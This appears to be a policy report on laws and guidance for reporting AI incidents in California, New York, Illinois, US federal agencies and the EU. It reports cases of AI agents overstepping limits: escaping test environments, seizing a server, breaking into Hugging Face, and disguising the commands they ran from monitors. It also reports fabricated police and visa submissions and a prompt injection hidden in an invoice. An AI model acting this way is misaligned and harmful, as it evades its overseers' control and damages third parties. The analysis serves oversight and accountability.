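The reports are exempt from public-records requests. The office or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies after strongly considering risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce an annual summary of anonymised, combined information for the legislature and governor.

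A useful summary will be hard to write. NASA can publish individual aviation reports without names because it receives so many from across the industry. California's law covers a handful of developers, and its definition is narrow. If the office received two reports in a year, even a sentence about "a loss of control during testing" might identify the company. The office could avoid this by publishing only totals, but those wouldn't help other developers fix anything.

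Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. This second duty is more relevant to the failures of 2026. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped during tests before release, so a regulator would want to know about this stage. But summaries of what a company thinks could go wrong are a poor substitute for records of actual incidents.

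The penalty for failing to report also applies only to these larger companies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the maximum as $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. For the smallest company subject to the penalty, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, compared with the maximum of 2.5% of turnover under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

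### Why the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify

A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 is any of four kinds of event. One of them depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which has its own definition. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

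- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight; or
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The four kinds of event apply to the break-in as follows.

| Kind of event | What the law requires | The Hugging Face break-in |
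|---|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of a model | Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or changing or copying them, with death or bodily injury as a result | Agents copied private code; nobody reported an injury |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | An autonomous cyberattack, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
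| Loss of control | Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents; nobody reported an injury |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three explain most of the officials' answer. The agents evaded their developer's control and attacked another company without anyone directing them, which is the sort of thing the legislature was worried about. But the law requires these events to be reported only after somebody has been hurt or the damage has become enormous.

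The fourth kind of event requires no injury, and one finding comes closer to qualifying. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had disguised which commands they ran. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception probably does not apply. The last condition is harder to meet, because METR's examples were all small and somebody would have to argue that disguising the commands made a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths materially more likely.

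The developer has to make that judgement first, because it holds the transcripts. OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August. METR published its findings on 26 August, three weeks after that deadline. Until then, nobody in the state government could have used them to challenge a decision not to report.

The other 2026 cases would not qualify either. Nobody has reported an injury from the Medicare breach, the Gemini break-ins, the false visa applications or the false police tip. The law does list theft by an unsupervised model, but the $18,400 taken from the invented wholesaler is far below the $1 billion threshold.

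In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader California bill, also by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to report, within 72 hours, incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified, since agents that can break out of a test and into another company have shown that they could cause more serious harm. Pho reports that Wiener thinks the governor was wrong to insist on the narrower law.

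SB 1047 was also stricter in other ways. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it would have required annual outside audits and set penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Many of the objections to SB 1047 had little to do with incident reporting, and California could adopt the bill's wider definition without its other provisions.

Despite the narrow threshold, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation after the break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI for more details about its security, as Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The state sued on 16 November, claiming that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). California could act without an incident report only because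 Hugging Face and OpenAI had already made the break-in public. If they had not, the state would not have learned of it through its reporting law.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August OpenAI asked California to go further than SB 53, which the company had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the proposal, which OpenAI's global affairs team posted on LinkedIn. Developers would have to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. They would also face stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

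OpenAI has an obvious commercial motive for the request. It said its own new controls had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports an expert's view that the request could help OpenAI keep its lead, because smaller competitors may struggle to pay for the same controls. The company also needed to repair its reputation.

The proposal is still a good one, because SB 53's 15-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an incident, which gives companies a small incentive not to check their transcripts. A duty to monitor would remove that incentive. But it would do little for reporting unless California also widened the definition of a reportable incident, because a company could detect a break-in within an hour and still not have to report it.

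### New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed more from California's SB 53 than it does now. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 had a broad definition of a safety incident, much like the one in SB 1047, and it also covered autonomous behaviour that no user had requested. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". Companies therefore do not have to work with two sets of definitions, but New York gave up much of the broader definition four months before an event that would have tested it.

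| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million; universities are exempt |
| Reach | Not limited to models developed or operated in the state | Models developed or operated at least partly in New York |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
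| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

A company that took 11 days to report a critical safety incident would meet California's deadline but miss New York's by more than a week. Most companies will have to report to both states, so they will probably follow the shorter deadline.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists two other differences. New York requires large developers to register and provide corporate information, so the state will have a list of the companies that must report to it. California protects employees who report dangers, and New York's act has no equivalent. This gap is significant because if a company wrongly decides that an event isn't reportable, an employee may be the only person outside its management who knows about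 the decision.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) says the law is based on the other two and includes the same duty to report critical safety incidents to the state, but adds some requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), says the most important addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. No other state requires one. An audit might find incidents that a company had missed or left out, but only if the auditor can examine the company's records and doesn't just compare its written policies with the law.

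KPMG suggests that the three laws could become a national standard by default. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects the same, partly because many developers will probably follow the strictest common rule everywhere instead of running a separate system for each state. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have also proposed frontier AI bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But states that copy one another's laws also copy the reporting threshold, and three laws that set it at an injury or a catastrophe will miss mostly the same events.

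Sending a report to three states also doesn't ensure that anyone compares it with reports from other companies. SB 53 doesn't expressly include regulators in other states among those who may receive a report. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using a secure platform on which financial regulators already exchange confidential material. New York is well placed to do this because it chose its financial regulator to receive the reports. The regulators may have little to share, however, while so few events qualify.

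None of these laws was written for the far larger number of agents that smaller companies and individuals run. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments, and most of those could take actions such as browsing the web or controlling a computer. Many supported finance and business operations, like the wholesaler's agent. If one of them steals from its owner, the owner has the same options as any other victim of a computer crime, and a state's frontier AI office may never hear about it.

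### The federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA published ten "key practices" for companies that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence" (SI). *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as the government's "now-preferred term". The name is misleading here because the document is about agents that companies already have, which combine a generative model with software that lets it use tools. NIST's AI centre has changed its name to match and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

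An event is an "SI control incident" if it meets all of these conditions:

1. One or more agents take significant actions.
2. The actions are "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take them.
3. The actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that the operator imposed to set the limits of the task or to keep humans in charge. These can be explicit or implicit.

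An event can meet the federal definition of an incident even if nobody is hurt and nobody outside the company is affected. The Hugging Face break-in easily qualifies. More usefully, so does the agents' takeover of a server inside OpenAI, which staff discovered six days before the break-in began, when no outsider had yet been harmed. That takeover counts as an incident in its own right under the federal definition, though it barely warranted attention under SB 53.

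The definition covers more than hacking. The agencies explain that a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates from an AI system. One event can be both. Their examples of control incidents outside cybersecurity include an agent that moves machinery without authorisation, contacts outsiders or makes payments that nobody approved.

The wording could cause arguments in cases like the false police tip. Anthropic had told its model to invent its own tasks, so the company could argue that the model followed its instructions. But nobody told the model to fabricate a witness statement about a homicide, and a ban on deceiving the police is about as clear as an implicit policy can be. The word "implicit" is useful because operators can't list in advance everything an agent shouldn't do, but it also leaves the company to decide afterwards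 what it had implicitly forbidden.

The document also covers near-misses. If an agent tries to reach the internet and a filter stops it, this would be a near-miss rather than an incident because the control held. The agencies want companies to study near-misses because they reveal weak controls before those weaknesses cause harm. Aviation's reporting system deals mainly with near-misses, but the state laws don't require companies to report them.

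### Attacks that the definition leaves out

The agencies treat an agent's actions as instructed if the agent was following a prompt injection or if an attacker had secretly trained its model to misbehave when it receives a certain signal (a backdoor). The theft from the invented wholesaler and attacks like EchoLeak are therefore not control incidents.

This separation makes sense because an agent deceived by an attacker needs better protection from hostile text, while an agent that breaks out of its test environment unprompted may need different training. Conventional cybersecurity reporting already covers attacks, and counting the two together would make it harder to see how often agents go wrong on their own.

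In the first hours, though, nobody may know what kind of event occurred. When the bookkeeper first sees that the agent changed a supplier's bank details, she can't tell whether it followed a hidden instruction in an invoice or made the change for some reason of its own. If the type of event determines who receives the report, a company could spend days classifying the event before telling anyone. It would be better for companies to report first and classify later, which California allows by accepting amended reports.

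### Three audiences for one incident

The last three of the ten practices concern reporting. Companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Affected parties need to know at once which of their systems the agent reached and which passwords it used. The government needs to know how serious the event is and whether other organisations are exposed. Other developers need to know the technical cause, but they can wait longer for it.

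OpenAI reported the Medicare breach by emailing an inbox for tips from the public, which shows what can go wrong when a company treats telling the victim as a formality. The federal document earlier recommends that developers set up their own channels for outsiders to report control incidents to them. It also recommends drills that include reporting. If OpenAI had practiced telling a foreign government about a breach, it would probably have looked for a telephone number.

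All ten practices are voluntary, and they leave much for each company to decide, including what counts as an incident and how to score its severity. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work. The lack of common scores matters because the definition covers only "significant" actions, so one company could report behaviour that another recorded as routine.

The number of incidents makes a common scale more urgent. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer. If that is roughly right, a government office that asked for every control incident would need a way to pick out the few that mattered, much as security staff need help sorting through 10,000 CVE Records a month.

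Detection is just as uncertain. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there was too much data for people to read. The agencies warn against relying on AI monitors alone and recommend outside auditors. Some critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and want the auditors to come from established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have more experience investigating break-ins but less experience working out why a model attempted one.

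### The White House's demand and the 2025 plan

The White House had been harsher a week before the key practices appeared. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the police tip, the administration's task force on advanced AI demanded that companies disclose such incidents immediately and ordered a process for reporting them. By then, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump, according to Duball.

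A demand from the White House can still be effective, since few AI companies want to quarrel with a government that buys their products and can investigate them. But "immediately" means little without a rule on which events count and when a company is considered to know about one. The key practices offer a usable definition of a reportable event, but they don't require companies to report one, and a later administration could easily drop the demand.

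The federal government had planned a different kind of channel. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI information sharing and analysis centre, modelled on the ISACs that banks and electricity companies use. The centre would circulate information about AI-related security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. It would suit a report of the hidden line in the fraudster's invoice, because other companies could search for that line in their own email. It seems less suited to a developer's report that its own agents escaped because of impossible test questions.

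*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a set of slides from a May 2026 NIST workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is continuous and runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments so that everyone can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. California has incident reporting but little information sharing. Developers report to the state, which guarantees only the annual summary in return.

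More than 400 people attended that workshop, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621, on 2 November. The report covers more than the key practices do, including attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse and malfunction as well as from unintended actions. It identifies future work, including updating NIST's general guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents, improving how companies monitor systems and collect evidence, and sharing information about incidents.

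It also calls for clearer responsibilities among the developers, deployers and users of AI. In the invoice case, each of them holds part of the evidence. Unless they agree in advance who preserves which logs and who reports the incident, each can reasonably assume that another will do it.

### How federal guidance could become binding in California

SB 53 links the state and federal systems. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative way to comply if it sets standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are at least substantially equivalent to California's and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, after which failing to meet that standard violates the California law.

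Because the law mentions guidance documents, a voluntary federal standard could become enforceable against any company that chose it. The key practices would be an interesting candidate because their definition covers many events that SB 53 does not. But they would need a firm deadline for notifying the government to be a convincing equivalent. A company would also have little reason to choose a standard that made it report more, unless the federal government already insisted on those reports.

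### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing voluntary arrangements with federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which has passed. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. This would be a change for the federal government, which CSIS notes has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

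The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so it could do the most to address incidents that companies miss or keep to themselves. An evaluator at OpenAI in early July might have learned, before the company decided whether to file a report, that agents had taken over a server. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would give developers a reason to prevent such actions, but also another reason to be careful about what they write down. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

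Johnson's article links to coverage of another proposal, a bill for a federal body that would investigate hacks carried out by AI, modeled on accident investigation. METR's main difficulty at OpenAI was that the company set the dates and scope of the inquiry. A federal body could address this, but only if Congress gave it the power to demand records. It would also need a way to learn about the hacks.

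The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that hasn't passed by then will have to start again in the next one. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties take effect two days earlier, on 1 January.

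## Reporting duties under the EU AI Act

The EU has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents since August 2025, five months before California's law took effect. Wei and Heim surveyed such rules in July 2025 and found that only the EU and China had adopted one for general-purpose AI.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report "serious incidents", and the shared term makes them easy to confuse. Article 73 requires companies that provide AI for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, to report to national authorities. Article 55 requires OpenAI and other developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

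The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four kinds of harm, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights; or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

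The third item makes this definition broader than California's, because discrimination can count even if nobody is injured. Near-misses don't count, however. DLA Piper reports wide criticism from industry that terms such as "serious" are vague or undefined.

### Article 73: high-risk systems

The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue guidance for companies on Article 73, and published a draft that September. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the draft's test for harm to property depends partly on how significant the property is and how permanent the damage is. For harm to the environment, the draft refers to existing EU directives, whose test is irreversible or long-lasting damage to ecosystems.

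The harm can be indirect, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then gives the wrong treatment. *Article 73* (full text on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the provider to report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

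Suppose an employer in Lyon discovers on 1 March 2028 that a new hiring tool has been marking down women, and tells the tool's provider on 6 March. The report is due by 16 March if the 15-day deadline runs from the employer's discovery, or by 21 March if it runs from the day the provider found out. The provider can send an incomplete report first, so it has little excuse for waiting until it understands the cause.

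After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule is useful for AI because an engineer who retrains a faulty model to diagnose it may destroy the best evidence. The national authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must tell the Commission about the incident immediately.

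For AI in medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law already has its own reporting rules. If a diagnostic tool contributed to a patient's death, the death would be reported under medical device law, while discrimination between patients would be reported under the AI Act. Anyone compiling a full record of AI failures in hospitals would have to combine reports made under both laws.

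### When Article 73 applies

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment usually called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed much of the law on high-risk AI. The rules on which systems are high-risk, and on what their providers must do before selling them, now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

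The amendment's new timetable doesn't include the reporting duty in Article 73, which is in a different chapter of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation, therefore lists the duty as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in one group of regulated products.

That follows the wording of the timetable, but the duty seems to apply to no one yet. Only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply yet. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. National authorities will therefore probably receive few compulsory reports before December 2027.

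The exemption could matter for much longer than the delay. A company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to report the tool's failures under Article 73. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030.

Article 73 probably wouldn't cover the invented invoice agent, because paying suppliers isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Article 55 wouldn't apply because the agent's vendor doesn't develop general-purpose models. The vendor would still have to report the theft under the Cyber Resilience Act if it sold the agent in the EU.

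### Article 55: the most capable models

The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 expressly excludes general-purpose models (European Commission (2025)). The duty for these models is one sentence in Article 55, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes in full. Developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

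The duty covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold is a tenth of California's, and a developer with 10,000 chips would pass it in about 29 days.

Article 55 doesn't define "undue delay", set a standard of causation or list what a report should contain. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills these gaps. Signing is voluntary, but following the Code is a recognised way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

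The Code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Those in the first, third and fourth rows below match the deadlines in Article 73.

| Kind of harm | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | Not listed | 5 days |
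| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days | 15 days |

OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report was due by 25 July.

That first report should give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and the evidence that it was involved. The company should also describe its response and recommend any action officials should take. While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

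By the final report, the company should have added a root cause analysis and any related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near-misses. The AI Office could learn from this about impossible test questions or ignored alarms, which a company might leave out of California's "short and plain statement". Ezell and colleagues observed in 2025 that the EU had not described how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on, so the quality will vary. A company could meet the request with its agents' full transcripts or with two paragraphs about a badly configured server.

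The Commission has published a reporting template for these models, which, according to act legal, makes clear that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. Article 78 of the Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information received under either duty. Neither the template nor Article 78 protects a company from penalties for what it reports, and the AI Office both receives the reports and enforces the law.

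The reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only a year later, three weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The Office can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*). The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

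### OpenAI's notification and the AI Office's response

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations.

The word "investigating" may overstate what has happened so far. Constantin (2026) gives the fullest public description of the formal steps in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient before sending formal requests for information. Constantin attributes this account to Euronews and had not independently verified it.

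The Commission's own statements are vaguer. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 14 October that the Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name OpenAI or Anthropic. A few days earlier, she had said the requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered whether those models run in environments they can't break out of.

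By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, according to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission still had to ask for the number of incidents sixteen months after the reporting duty began.

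Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about its agents' use of RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Independent security researchers revealed the episode and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm the allegation and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information. OpenAI also hadn't reported that agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

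Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, since it reported only the gravest case. That is plausible, but the company may also have doubted the researchers' account or been slow to investigate. Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI broke the law. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, describes the missing RubyGems report as one the Act required, whereas Euractiv notes that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

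### Whether the break-in was reportable

Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI may not have had to report even the Hugging Face break-in. Fischer and Presta set out the argument: nobody died or was hurt, the agents didn't disrupt critical infrastructure, and there was no clear breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property.

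The last point is the most debatable, because the agents copied four private collections of code. But Hugging Face still had the originals, so a test based on whether the damage is permanent would be awkward to apply. The case for a breach of fundamental rights would be stronger if the collections had contained personal data. Fischer and Presta say that most of the reported attacks by agents exposed no personal data.

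The case for reporting cybersecurity breaches relies mainly on documents outside the Act. The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models count these breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI chose to sign, sets a separate five-day deadline for reporting them. A signatory would therefore have little credibility arguing that breaches don't need to be reported, though a developer that hasn't signed could argue this more easily.

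Some legal scholars think the duty does not depend on the Commission's goodwill. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article to support the opposite view.

The Act's wording favours the narrow reading, because its list of harms has no catch-all category that could cover a break-in. The broader reading fits the law's purpose better. Article 55 covers models that could cause harm on a very large scale, and an autonomous attack on another company is some of the best early evidence of that danger. If the AI Office penalised a company for failing to report a break-in, the company could challenge the decision before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what the Act means.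 OpenAI's decision to report doesn't show which reading is correct, since companies can report incidents voluntarily.

The simplest solution would be to add serious cybersecurity breaches to the Act's definition. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in the same month as the break-in, but it dealt mainly with simplification and delay.

### Whether the Act covers models in testing

The second legal difficulty is that all the agents in the Hugging Face case were taking part in a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers such tests.

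Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the AI Act is "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing something on the market. The Act applies to foreign companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to its text as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). It can therefore apply to OpenAI, which is based in California, but it might not cover a model that has not been released. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office can use its powers over models still in testing.

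The Commission takes a broader view and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Under the Code, signatories should likewise report serious incidents throughout a model's life.

The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent inside another company's servers is certainly in the real world, but OpenAI meant to run its test in isolation, and the Act's rules on real-world testing mostly concern planned trials. A lawyer could argue that an accidental escape is still part of an exempt laboratory test, though it would be odd for the Act to give a company more freedom because its containment had failed.

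This dispute matters more than the one over cybersecurity breaches because the best-known incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing. GovAI recommends that reporting rules explicitly cover near-misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

### What the AI Act doesn't provide

The AI Act sets up an EU database where providers register high-risk AI systems, but it doesn't create a public database of incidents. Incident reports go to officials, who must keep sensitive parts confidential and have no general duty to publish the rest. A researcher who wanted to know how often hiring tools had discriminated would still have to rely on collections of press reports such as the AI Incident Database.

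Developers don't routinely learn from one another's reports either. If OpenAI tells the AI Office that its agents escaped through a shared server, the Office has no standing obligation to warn Google. It can share some information informally. Uuk says that in November the Office gave the Act's Advisory Forum, whose members come from business and civil society, an overview of technological developments that included incidents. Such an overview may help advisers follow events, but engineers would need technical details to check their own systems.

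An outside investigation isn't compulsory, even after a very serious incident. Under Article 73, the provider carries out its own investigation and cooperates with the authorities, and the company also writes its own root cause analysis under the Code. The AI Office may choose to examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

The Digital Omnibus gave the AI Office some stronger powers, including to inspect premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to keep its data. These powers apply to AI systems under its supervision, such as an application that a developer builds on its own model, but not to the models themselves. They also cover only premises in the EU, and OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies, according to Martino Lena.

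Without something like that, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that criticises the Act for basing its most demanding duties on developers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

Even the Office's strongest sanction, restricting a model's sale, might not lead to better explanations. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that this power is one of the Act's best tools, but that a company can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. The next model may have been trained with the same methods and run in the same test environment. Pandit suggests checking whether companies keep the promises they made in the Code, and possibly cutting their models' internet access until they fix the problem.

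## The dispute over publishing reports: learning, liability and secrecy

Officials in California and the EU can now receive detailed accounts of AI failures, but they have no general duty to pass them on to other developers or the public. Supporters of wider publication argue that people cannot avoid failures they haven't heard about. Companies worry that the details would help attackers, plaintiffs and competitors. These concerns are more serious for some failures than others, so a rule that suits reports of jailbreaks may be wrong for reports of badly designed tests.

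### Warning users and instructing attackers

Publication lets other companies fix a weakness before it harms them. Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own agents because a competitor had announced one. Attackers may also know about weaknesses that companies keep secret. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake detection company Reality Defender, argued in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) that when organisations hide security problems, the hackers are "the only ones that know".

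The threat of publication also pushes vendors to act, which is why coordinated disclosure usually sets a deadline.

However, a published warning can also show attackers what to do. A report that reproduces the hidden line from the fraudster's invoice would help two hundred vendors test their agents, but any thief could copy the line and use it. Economists have tried to measure both effects for ordinary software.

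### Faster patches and more attacks

The evidence that publication speeds up repairs is fairly good. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability reports, to see how disclosure affected the time vendors took to release patches. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch if the flaw was public. If the daily chance rises from 1% to 2.5%, for example, the average wait falls from 100 days to 40. But disclosure was not random, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws that become public early.

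Measuring whether publication brings more attacks is harder, because victims often don't notice or report attacks. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, avoided this problem by using 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no real users, which make attacks easy to recognise. They recorded traffic in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and searched it for attempts to exploit 328 vulnerabilities picked at random from a database of CVE entries. They compared attacks on vulnerabilities that were secret, public without a patch, or patched.

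They reported that publishing a flaw raised attacks by 0.74 per computer per day, and that a patch for a known flaw cut them by 0.48. Their table doesn't support these figures. Attacks on public, unpatched flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but they counted this as a rise of 1.96. After correcting this and some smaller errors, the increase after publication is about 0.27 attacks a day, and the effect of a patch is close to zero. A regression in the same paper, which allows for differences between flaws, puts the increase at 0.11.

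Publication therefore seems to attract some attacks, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks. Honeypots also record attempts rather than losses, and they miss attackers who target a particular company. When a patch came out at the same time as a flaw became public, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Arora and colleagues suggest that attackers study the patch to learn what was wrong.

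*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that attacks spread faster and reached more targets under full disclosure than under more limited disclosure. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks didn't change, because they came earlier and tailed off sooner. Earlier attacks leave defenders less time to prepare, which is a good reason to delay publication until there is a fix, as coordinated disclosure usually does, but not to keep the flaw secret permanently.

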